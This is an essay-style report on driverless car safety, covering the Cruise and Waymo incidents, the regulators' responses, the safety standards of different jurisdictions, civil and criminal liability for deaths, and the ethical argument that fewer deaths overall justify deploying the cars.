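On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but ran her over, then stopped. A careful human driver might not have done any better up to that point.

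Then the car started moving again. Its software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over out of traffic after most collisions. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before stopping. She survived with serious injuries. Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision, but a human driver who had just run someone over would probably not have moved the car.

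More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Its statements to the press described the other driver's collision and its own car's braking, but left out the dragging. In meetings with regulators, staff did not mention that the car had moved again after stopping. They tried to play the full video, but connection problems interrupted it. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said Cruise had shown it the video only up to the first stop. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found no deliberate plan to deceive, but it criticised the company's leadership and its hostile attitude to regulators.

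The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. It concluded that the cars weren't safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. A paper from the California State Assembly lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit.

Cruise stopped running driverless cars nationwide two days later. It recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they responded after a collision, and its chief executive resigned. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and it later faced a federal criminal charge over a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it.

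The cover-up certainly made things worse for Cruise, but many people's conclusion that it destroyed the company is uncertain. The DMV learned about the dragging and the omission at roughly the same time, so nobody can tell what it would have done if Cruise had disclosed everything on the first day. Cruise also already had a poor reputation. In August 2023, the DMV had asked it to halve its San Francisco fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine.

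### A child near a school in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press's summary of the NTSB's preliminary account, five cars were queuing at a stop sign when the girl got out of the last one and hurried into the road between it and the car ahead. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked but hit her with the right side of its front end. She fell, then walked to the kerb by herself. A Waymo employee in Michigan, one of the remote staff who advise the cars, contacted the emergency services.

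Waymo told NHTSA about the collision the same day. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations, but the service kept running.

Waymo said its car had slowed to below 6 mph before the impact, and that its model showed an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The model assumes the human was also driving at 17 mph before braking, so it doesn't test whether that was too fast beside a line of cars dropping off children. A slightly lower speed could have made a large difference. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the braking that slowed the Waymo from 17 to 6 mph would have stopped a car that started at just under 16 mph in the same distance (17² − 6² = 253, or about 15.9²).

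### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be about to cross the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for buses and then driving on too soon.

Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to stop them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. Software that it released widely in mid-September had a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Each feature was reasonable by itself, but together they created a new fault in which a car waiting correctly for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive past to make room.

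NHTSA opened an inquiry in October after a news report about a case in Atlanta on 22 September. Austin's school district documented 19 cases and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. NHTSA followed up on that request in an email to Waymo. The company updated its cars by 17 November and formally recalled 3,067 of them in December. District officials told School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, that violations continued after the update and that Waymo had not paused its service.

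In a later case, the mistake was made by a human adviser. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Someone in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the same bus illegally. School Bus Fleet reported that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how driverless car companies use remote staff.

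The NTSB is also investigating a case on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Koopman had already judged in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully solved the problem. NHTSA seems to have similar doubts. On 6 November 2026 it opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, because most of the cases it had identified came after the fix. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

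None of these incidents is known to have injured a child. Surveys of American school bus drivers suggest that motorists illegally pass school buses about 40 million times a school year, or roughly once per 80,000 miles of all driving. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers do this before deciding on the recall. Outsiders can't compare Waymo's rate with that of human drivers because NHTSA has kept the total number of Waymo's cases confidential.

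### Freeway construction zones

Waymo had even more trouble with construction zones. In a second recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company described 13 occasions when its cars entered closed parts of freeways. Six were in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

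Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide and recalled 3,871 cars in June. It told Quartz (2026) that it had "identified an area of improvement regarding performance around freeway construction zones." Updated software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car if it might be in one. Remote staff could also do more to help. Every driverless car had the update by 29 June. Waymo's filing gives 25 June as the start of its return to freeways, but *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return only at the end of July, so the cars were probably back on freeways before they carried passengers there.

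This was Waymo's second recall in two months. In May it had reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Waymo had no software fix ready, so it updated its maps and tightened the limits on driving in bad weather. A company can often make such changes within days because they don't require the car to become more capable.

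Despite the construction fix, three Waymos entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. In a widely shared video, an officer swerves in front of the Waymo to make it slow down. Potter gives both dates in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

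On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any freeway in California. News reports, including KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), made the order public on 17 November. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the hazard came from "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, and that these had continued despite the restrictions and corrections after May.

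Waymo then withdrew its driverless cars from freeways in its other markets too, where the DMV has no authority. It still tests on freeways with specialists at the wheel and still offers rides on ordinary streets. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it can return to California's freeways. As of 18 November, the DMV had not said how long that might take.

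The 16 known entries into construction zones happened on only four days, which is hard to reconcile with Waymo's description of the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". Human drivers also enter construction zones by mistake, but seven of them rarely do so in one region on the same day, as cars running the same software can.

None of the 16 entries is known to have ended in a collision, but by the formula used earlier for records without deaths, 16 safe outcomes rule out, with 95% confidence, only a collision risk above about 17% per entry. Because the entries came in clusters, they provide less evidence than 16 independent trials would. If even one entry in 20 ended with a car hitting a road worker at speed, Waymo would have needed to act long before the crash statistics showed a problem.

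In its order, the DMV was in effect applying the test of absence of unreasonable risk to a hazard faced mainly by people working in the road. The order didn't depend on Waymo's average crash rate, and Waymo's cars may well pass the other test, a positive risk balance, by a wide margin.

### Waiting for the first death

As of early December 2026, no car without a human driver or supervisor is publicly known to have killed someone through its own mistake, in any country. In all three known fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos, someone else appears to have set off the crash. Herzberg's death comes closest, but Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to be watching the road.

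Other deaths that news reports attribute to "self-driving" cars involve driver assistance. *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026) describes how a Tesla hit and killed a 71-year-old pedestrian in October 2026, reportedly while using Full Self-Driving, which requires a human driver's supervision despite its name. *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving* (Chen, 2026) reports that Tesla settled a lawsuit in June 2026 over a pedestrian's death in Arizona in 2023 that involved the same system. A driverless car may also have killed someone in a crash that went unreported, especially in China.

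Waymo expects that a self-driving car will eventually kill somebody. At a technology conference in San Francisco in October 2025, an interviewer asked its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept such a death if self-driving cars reduced road deaths overall. Slashdot's *Society Will Accept a Death Caused By a Robotaxi, Waymo Co-CEO Says* reproduces part of the account by TechCrunch, the news site that organised the event.

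Mawakana did say yes. Witherite Law Group's *Fatalities Are Not Acceptable* quotes her as saying, "I think that society will." Daily Dot quotes more of her answer, in which she said Waymo worries about such days and plans for them: "we don't say 'whether.' We say 'when.'" She added that the challenge was making sure society held companies to a high enough standard of safety.

The headlines were accurate, though some left out the condition that deaths would fall overall. The law firm accused Mawakana of presenting human death as acceptable for the sake of innovation, but she had predicted how other people would react without saying that they should react that way. The firm's founder is a personal-injury lawyer, so the firm had its own reasons for publicising the remark.

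It is reasonable to expect that a fleet that keeps growing will eventually cause a fatal crash. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that half of the human drivers involved in fatal crashes cause them. Human drivers would then cause about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on streets like Waymo's. A fleet that caused 80% to 90% fewer would cause one every 450 million to 900 million miles, or one every two to four and a half years at Waymo's pace in mid-2026. At the same rate, 20,000 cars driving a billion miles a year in total would cause one or two a year.

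Nobody has yet been able to test whether Mawakana is right about how society will react. After Herzberg's death, Americans kept tolerating self-driving tests in general, but Uber never recovered its position. The Independent reported that Mawakana believes a death would not threaten Waymo's ability to keep operating, which is a stronger prediction than that society will accept the technology.

### Harm, strangeness and candour

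| Case | Worst harm | How unusual for a human driver | Disclosure by the company | Strongest official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | One death | Rare: the car detected her but didn't brake in time | Settled and cooperated with investigators | Arizona suspended testing |
| Cruise, 2023 | Serious injury | Rare: it moved off with a person underneath | Left out the dragging | Loss of driverless permits |
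| Santa Monica, 2026 | Minor injury | Common | Told NHTSA the same day | Two investigations |
| School buses, 2025–26 | None known | Common | Recall, two months after an inquiry opened | Three investigations |
| Construction zones, 2026 | None known | Happens, but seldom in clusters | Paused freeway rides, then filed a recall | Freeway ban in California |

Harm seems to affect how people react to a crash or failure mostly when they think the machine caused it. The Santa Monica collision did more harm than the construction-zone incidents but had smaller consequences for Waymo. None of the three deaths in crashes involving its cars is known to have led to any restriction.

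Public attention is even less proportionate to harm. In the week of Mawakana's interview, a Waymo killed KitKat, a cat who lived in a corner shop in San Francisco. Neighbours built a shrine, and a city supervisor called for local votes on whether to allow driverless cars. The cat's death seems to have caused more protest in the city than the fatal six-car pileup there nine months earlier.

The idea that stranger failures draw harsher responses fits the two older cases well. It fits the 2026 cases less well, because human drivers also pass school buses illegally every day and sometimes drive into roadworks. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues also suggested that the response in Santa Monica would be especially harsh, since participants blamed a machine more than a person when a pedestrian stepped out without warning. But officials responded more mildly there than in any other case. Unlike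 the participants, they had the car's recordings and were responding to a real crash rather than a questionnaire.

Candour mattered at Cruise, because the DMV gave misrepresentation as one of its reasons for acting. But it evidently wasn't enough for Waymo, which reported the construction incidents, paused the service itself and was still banned. In both the school bus and freeway cases, the failure recurred after the company had said it was dealt with. The DMV cited repetition as its reason for the freeway order, and NHTSA opened its second school bus inquiry because so many cases followed the fix. Officials seem to accept an apology and a software update once, but a second failure of the same kind casts doubt on whether the company understands its own cars.

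The reaction also depends on who has the power to act. Austin's school district could ask Waymo to stay away at certain hours and issue $300 tickets, but the cars kept driving. The cars stopped using freeways when California's DMV objected, because the DMV can restrict a permit.

Five cases can't show which of these explanations matters most, because each case differs from the others in several ways. Cruise's crash was worse, stranger and less honestly reported than the one in Santa Monica, and any of these differences could explain why it ended so differently. The companies also had different reputations. Uber was testing a prototype, while Waymo had driven hundreds of millions of driverless miles by late 2026. Much of the evidence about Waymo's failures, including the explanations of what went wrong, also comes from Waymo's own filings.

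News coverage also affects which cases people hear about. After a car hit a pedestrian in Los Angeles in July 2026 and then swerved into a Waymo, ABC7 San Francisco's headline was *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). The Waymo hadn't touched the woman. Someone who judged driverless cars by headlines would count this crash against the Waymo and would never hear about collisions that a Waymo avoided.

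## Law: the required standard and who answers for a death

Regulators decide whether driverless cars may use public roads, usually before the cars have driven enough for anyone to measure how often they kill people. If one does kill someone, courts decide who is liable. Because regulators mostly consider a whole fleet and a court considers one crash, a company can hold every permit it needs and still lose a lawsuit. US federal law explicitly provides that meeting a vehicle safety standard does not exempt a carmaker from liability.

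### Permission to drive

Most governments describe the kind of driver a self-driving car must match, or forbid unreasonable risk, rather than set a maximum death rate. They leave each company to argue that its cars meet the standard.

| Where | Required standard | Numerical limit | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | None | Act passed in 2024, safety principles still in draft |
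| European Union | No more risk than comparable manual driving | One death per 10 million hours, as an example | In force since 2022, mostly for small numbers of cars |
| Germany | National or EU approval, plus a human supervisor | None of its own | In force since 2021 |
| UN regulation | At least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | None | Adoption due in January 2027 |
| US federal law | No standard for automated driving, but recalls for dangerous defects | None | Bill introduced in February 2026 |
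| California | State permits, which officials can suspend or restrict | None | In force |

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims to ensure that self-driving cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that they make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. It requires a statement of safety principles, which the transport secretary will use to decide which cars may drive themselves. The draft statement, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the standard at the lowest level the Act allows, equivalent to careful and competent drivers.

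BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, reports that the consultation on the draft ran until 9 September and that the final version is due before Parliament in 2027. The government expects the full system to be ready by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). Until then, companies can run trials and pilot services.

A careful and competent driver isn't drunk, tired or distracted, so the standard is higher than that of the average driver. But the draft doesn't set a numerical standard. The department argues that small pilots can't produce enough data to test one, that crash rates vary by road and some police records are unreliable, and that crash figures arrive only after the decision to allow the cars. The first reason is especially strong because, at Britain's rate of about 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without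 a death to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than the average driver.

The transport secretary will therefore judge how the cars behave. The ten draft principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, driving predictably and staying within the car's operating conditions. The department expects cars that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers. But passing a driving test is weaker evidence of safety for software than for a person. An examiner who watches a learner drive for 40 minutes can assume that the learner would also recognise an overturned lorry, while software that passed the same test could still drive into one.

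It is also unclear who counts as a careful and competent driver. The Dutch vehicle authority means someone good enough to train as a driving examiner. Waymo uses a simulated driver who never looks away from the danger. In workshops for the British government, many members of the public found the phrase ambiguous, although they could easily describe how such a person drives.

In an earlier British consultation, 56% of respondents supported the standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission had also considered requiring self-driving cars to be as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. They left the choice to ministers.

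Under the draft, companies should also avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users, even if the roads become safer overall. Average death rates hide this kind of increase. The fleet in the earlier example that saved 60 lives but killed ten wheelchair users would have trouble meeting this principle.

### Europe's death rate per hour

A footnote to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains the only numerical death rate in these rules. The suggested rate is one death in 10 million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour), based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. This figure is only indicative, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that its cars are no more dangerous than comparable human-driven services.

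To convert the figure to miles, we have to assume an average speed:

| Average speed | Miles per death | Deaths per 100 million miles | Compared with the US rate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 200 million | 0.50 | 2.2 times safer |
| 30 mph | 300 million | 0.33 | 3.3 times safer |
| 60 mph | 600 million | 0.17 | 6.6 times safer |

At 20 mph, the limit of one death per 10 million hours is about the same as Britain's current average death rate, so it would do little to reduce deaths in slow city traffic in a country that is already safe. A per-hour limit is also easier for slow cars to meet, because a robotaxi stuck in traffic adds hours but few miles and can cause more deaths per mile without exceeding the limit. Mobileye's target of one death per billion hours is a hundred times stricter.

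Before selling its cars, a manufacturer can't show through test driving alone that they meet the limit. The cars would have to drive 30 million hours without a death to show this with 95% confidence. The EU approves most driverless vehicles only in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of each type per year. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need five and a half years to drive that many hours. The estimate submitted for approval therefore has to come mostly from simulation and engineering arguments.

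The regulation defines "unreasonable risk" as more overall risk than manual driving in comparable conditions. Engineers would call this test a positive risk balance. The regulation also has separate rules for particular hazards, such as requiring cars to detect wheelchair users and forbidding them to prioritize some people's lives over others' because of personal characteristics.

Some of these separate rules are stricter than a human standard. One requires a car to slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstacle. In Santa Monica, Waymo's car slowed from 17 mph to below 6 mph, or by roughly 18 km/h. It might have narrowly failed such a test, even though the attentive human driver in Waymo's model would have slowed by only about 5 km/h.

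Detailed rules can also miss an important danger. The European regulation requires a car to aim to stop after a crash and then to reach a safe standstill, but Cruise's car was pulling over to safety when it dragged a pedestrian.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) criticised the draft rules for allowing cars that were no safer than existing traffic. It wanted a higher standard that also counted serious injuries. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since begun to lift the limit on vehicle numbers, but only for cars that park themselves at speeds of up to 30 km/h.

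EU approval covers the vehicle, but member states still regulate where it may drive. Germany legalised driverless cars in defined areas in 2021. The federal vehicle authority approves the car, and state authorities approve the area. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the car off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but doesn't have to watch it constantly.

### The UN regulation and American law

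In June 2026, a UN forum approved what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They are not yet in force. According to a United Nations notice dated 30 July (2026), the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries in a 1958 treaty object. The United States doesn't belong to that treaty but does belong to a separate 1998 agreement, under which each country decides how much of a UN rule to put into its own law.

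*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, describes the version drafted for the 1998 agreement. The draft requires companies to present a safety case, submit to audits and report incidents after launch. It says that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" but sets no numerical limits.

The version for the 1958 treaty adds the competent and careful human driver as a "general concept". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to let each manufacturer decide how to apply the concept, as long as it explains its method. Under this proposal, two companies could meet the same standard by comparing their cars with quite different drivers.

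American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves them before sale. As of March 2026, Sidley found no federal regulation of automated driving comparable to the EU's. NHTSA can investigate a car already on the road and require a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk. The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace separate state rules with a clearer federal framework.

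In California, a company needs permits from the DMV to test and deploy driverless cars, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. It doesn't have to show that its cars are safer than human drivers by any fixed margin. The DMV's main power is to suspend or restrict a permit, as it did with Cruise and Waymo. When a driverless car broke a traffic law, police used to have no driver to ticket, but since July 2026 they have been able to issue the company a notice of noncompliance.

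### One fatal crash, three kinds of claim

Suppose a driverless taxi turns right at night and kills a woman who is crossing with the signal. The car's cameras captured her, but its software misclassified her reflective jacket as a road sign. The company's records contain 12 similar errors that injured nobody. If the car had slowed down whenever its software had low confidence in what it had detected, she would have lived. The fleet causes 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers.

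If a person had been driving, her family would have a simple case. The driver failed to give way, and in many American states breaking a traffic law is enough to establish negligence. With nobody at the wheel, the family has to make a different claim:

| Claim | What the family must show | Main evidence | The company's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the company | Its staff failed to take reasonable care | What they knew about the 12 mistakes | Nobody could have foreseen this one |
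| Defective product | The design was unreasonably dangerous | Software, test results and expert witnesses | The safer design would have caused other crashes |
| Company treated as the driver | A careful driver would have given way | Video of the crash | A careful driver would have hit her too |

In a negligence claim, the family has to show that people at the company made careless decisions, perhaps months before the crash. The 12 earlier mistakes would greatly help the family show this. Without them, a jury might decide that the engineers had been careful, even though any attentive driver would have noticed the woman.

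Product liability focuses on the car rather than its makers' conduct. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the car's design, which is unlikely when every car runs the same software. A missing warning is also a weak argument, because the company had no chance to warn a pedestrian. The remaining claim is that the design itself was defective. Some courts ask whether the car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and many ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm at an acceptable cost. Under either test, the victim's family will probably need experts who can explain the software.

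If the law treated the company as the driver, the family could skip most of this. A court would compare the car's driving with a careful person's, and it wouldn't matter how the software worked or whether its engineers could have foreseen the mistake.

Some European victims can get compensation more easily. In Germany, a car's registered keeper is liable for deaths and injuries even if they did nothing wrong, up to €10 million when the car was driving itself. In Britain, the car's insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. A new EU directive on defective products explicitly covers software and lets courts presume a defect if a case is too technically complex for the victim to prove one. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

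### Why a good average is no defence

Courts don't subtract the people a defendant has saved from those it has harmed, so the company in the example can't defeat the family's claim by showing that its cars kill 20 people over a distance in which human drivers would kill 100. Similarly, a surgeon with the best record in the country is still liable for operating on the wrong leg.

The same thing follows from the usual test for a design defect, which compares the car with a safer version of itself:

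a design is unreasonable if *B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the cost of the safer design, *P* is the number of deaths it would prevent and *L* is the value of preventing each one. Suppose that making its cars slow down when unsure would cost the company $3 million a year, mostly through slower trips, and prevent one death every two years. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $13 million, so the benefit would be at least $6.5 million a year, and the company should have made the change. The formula doesn't include the human death rate, so the answer would be the same however safe human drivers were. Juries rarely do the calculation in this form, and may punish a company that did.

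Fleet data about the alternative design can still help the company. If slowing down in uncertain situations would cause rear-end crashes that killed one person a year, the change would do more harm than good. American courts generally reject an alternative design that creates dangers as great as those it removes. A jury may also take a low overall death rate as evidence that the company wasn't reckless, which matters for punitive damages, the extra sum meant to punish a defendant.

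Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, would give average safety a larger role. In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), he argued that a manufacturer should generally meet its duty to design a safe car if pre-launch testing shows that its cars crash no more than half as often as human-driven ones. Courts would still hold it liable for bugs that made the car malfunction. The proposal would make costs more predictable and reward companies for improving overall safety. But deaths are too rare for pre-launch testing to show that the cars halve them, so it could show such an improvement only for ordinary crashes.

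### The Benavides verdict against Tesla

The largest American verdict so far over a car that steered itself involved a driver-assistance system rather than a driverless car. In April 2019, George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old who was standing next to the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

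Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom threw out the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation, leaving defective design and failure to warn for the jury. The misrepresentation claim failed because Tesla had no direct duty of that kind to the two victims, according to WSHB, a law firm that represents defendants. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that a jury could find the design defective partly because drivers could turn Autopilot on where it wasn't designed to work, including on the road where the crash happened. Bloom also held that McGee's careless driving didn't automatically make him solely responsible, especially since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025).

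In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had already settled, responsible for the rest. Tesla owed about $243 million, made up of $200 million in punitive damages and $42.6 million for its share of about $129 million in compensation. It had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that the car wasn't defective, that McGee alone caused the crash and that the company had no duty to warn. Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups filed a brief in July. They argue that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry.

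The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), which summarised a report by Electrek. The punitive damages are 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation but only 1.6 times the total, so the limit would reduce them only if the court based it on Tesla's share.

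The verdict is weak evidence of how a jury would treat a robotaxi company with a good safety record. California juries had sided with Tesla in two Autopilot trials in 2023, and in those cases the people injured or killed were in the Tesla. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to use the technology, and the same would be true of most people hit by a robotaxi. The jury also assigned two thirds of the blame to the Tesla's inattentive driver, and a robotaxi would have no such driver.

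The finding about operating conditions would carry over most directly. A robotaxi company decides where its cars may drive, so it would have trouble explaining a death on a road it hadn't approved. A Waymo car created this kind of risk when it took a wrong turn onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Holding a computer driver to a human standard

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, want American states to adopt the third kind of claim in the table. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they proposed a legal category called the "computer driver". A computer driver would owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver, and the manufacturer would pay if the computer failed in that duty.

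There are two practical reasons for the proposal. First, several states name the automated driving system as the legal driver, but software has no money and can't be sued. Second, product liability claims are expensive. A family that has lost someone may find lawyers willing to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on software experts, but a cyclist with a broken wrist probably won't. Under the proposal, the cyclist would only have to show that the car drove through a red light, as in a claim against a human driver.

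The standard works well for mistakes that people also recognise as bad driving, but it is harder to apply to unusual situations. Suppose a robotaxi brakes for a plastic bag that it mistakes for a child, and the car behind hits it. No careful person would have braked, so the company might be liable, even if braking when in doubt saves children's lives overall. The standard could discourage a cautious design that makes the fleet safer.

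A human standard may also be too low for a machine that can look in every direction at once. If a child runs out too suddenly for any human driver to stop, a car that could have stopped but didn't would still meet that standard. Ryan Abbott's *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) suggests that once computers are safer than people, courts should judge people by what computers can do. Widen and Koopman's proposal partly avoids the problem because it would leave product liability in place, so the child's family could still argue that the car's design was defective.

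Claims that are easier to win seem unlikely to make robotaxis too expensive if damages are ordinary. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths than the American average would have 0.22 deaths per 100 million miles. If the company paid $10 million for every death, including those it didn't cause, it would spend 2.2 cents per mile, or 11 cents on a five-mile ride. At $243 million per death, it would spend $2.67 on the same ride. Large punitive awards are therefore a much greater threat to the business than the duty of care itself.

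### Criminal responsibility

After the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not the engineers and managers responsible for Uber's own safety failures. In 2019, an Arizona county attorney found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation.

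Prosecutors had a practical reason to focus on Vasquez. A video showed her failing to do a specific job, while the company's failures were many decisions by many people, each of whom could say someone else was responsible for catching the danger.

A driverless car has no safety driver like Vasquez to charge, so prosecutors would have to look elsewhere, possibly to a remote adviser. If a child had been crossing when Waymo's adviser wrongly told the car that a school bus had no active signals, the adviser might have faced charges. But one wrong answer is rarely enough for a crime, because American prosecutors generally have to prove at least a gross departure from ordinary care and, for recklessness, that the person knowingly took a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

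A company is not reckless in that sense merely because it knows its large fleet will eventually kill somebody. Every carmaker knows this about its cars, and every government knows it about its roads. A low average death rate is more useful to a company here than in a civil claim, because it helps show that running the service is justified. It would help a manager much less if they knew about a particular lethal fault, could have fixed it cheaply and kept the cars running.

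Prosecutors can also charge the company, although convictions for deaths caused by a design are rare. Indiana tried Ford for reckless homicide after three teenagers died when their Pinto caught fire in 1978, and the jury acquitted Ford. In Britain, corporate manslaughter requires a gross failure in which senior managers played a substantial part. Lying to regulators is easier to prove, because prosecutors can compare what a company reported with what its staff knew. The federal criminal case against Cruise was about its false report, not the pedestrian's injuries.

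Some countries have written new rules for this situation. Once the British Act is in force, prosecutors won't be able to charge the person in the driver's seat over how an authorised car drove itself. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously injured as a result. French law makes the manufacturer criminally liable for deaths and injuries while its system is driving, but only if it was at fault. In all of these countries, a careful company's car could kill someone without anyone having committed a crime, which is one form of what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

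## Ethical argument: whether fewer deaths overall justify deaths caused by machines

A court can decide who must pay for a death without deciding whether the car should have been on the road. The usual moral defence of self-driving cars is that they will kill fewer people than human drivers do. That is a good reason to allow cars that make everyone safer, but it doesn't excuse a company for a fault it could have fixed, and it isn't yet a reason to ban human driving.

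### The lives-saved argument

The strongest version of the argument has four premises:

1. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year.
2. Self-driving cars would kill fewer people over the same journeys.
3. A death is equally bad whether a person or a machine was driving.
4. If two ways of travelling serve people about equally well at a similar cost, society should allow and encourage the one that kills fewer people.

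It follows that society should allow and encourage self-driving cars, even though they will kill some people. Supporters can still regard each of those deaths as a tragedy, but they argue that banning the cars would lead to more deaths because people would drive instead.

The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin made the case in medical terms in a *New York Times* essay in December 2025. In an interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), he compared the daily death toll to losing a plane with more than 100 people aboard, and said that if driving were a disease, "we would have declared war". Researchers end a medical trial early if a treatment works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving anyone a placebo. Slotkin thought Waymo's results were that clear, and this main comparison from his essay is quoted in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog,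 Schneier on Security.

The comparison with a medical trial works better for injuries than for deaths. Slotkin looked at about 100 million miles of driving, over which human drivers on similar streets would have been involved in only about two fatal crashes. Medical researchers also assign patients to the treatment or the placebo at random, but nobody has randomly assigned trips to Waymo or to human drivers. A successful trial justifies using the drug it tested, whereas Slotkin wanted to expand the use of autonomous vehicles in general. Only Waymo has published enough data to support the second premise, and its record on deaths so far is promising but inconclusive.

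Zipper (2026), writing for Bloomberg, is sceptical of the argument and points out that it implies rules that hold the cars back are "effectively killing people". That would be true of a rule that kept a safer car off the road, but the same rule may also keep out a more dangerous car, and regulators often can't tell in advance which is which.

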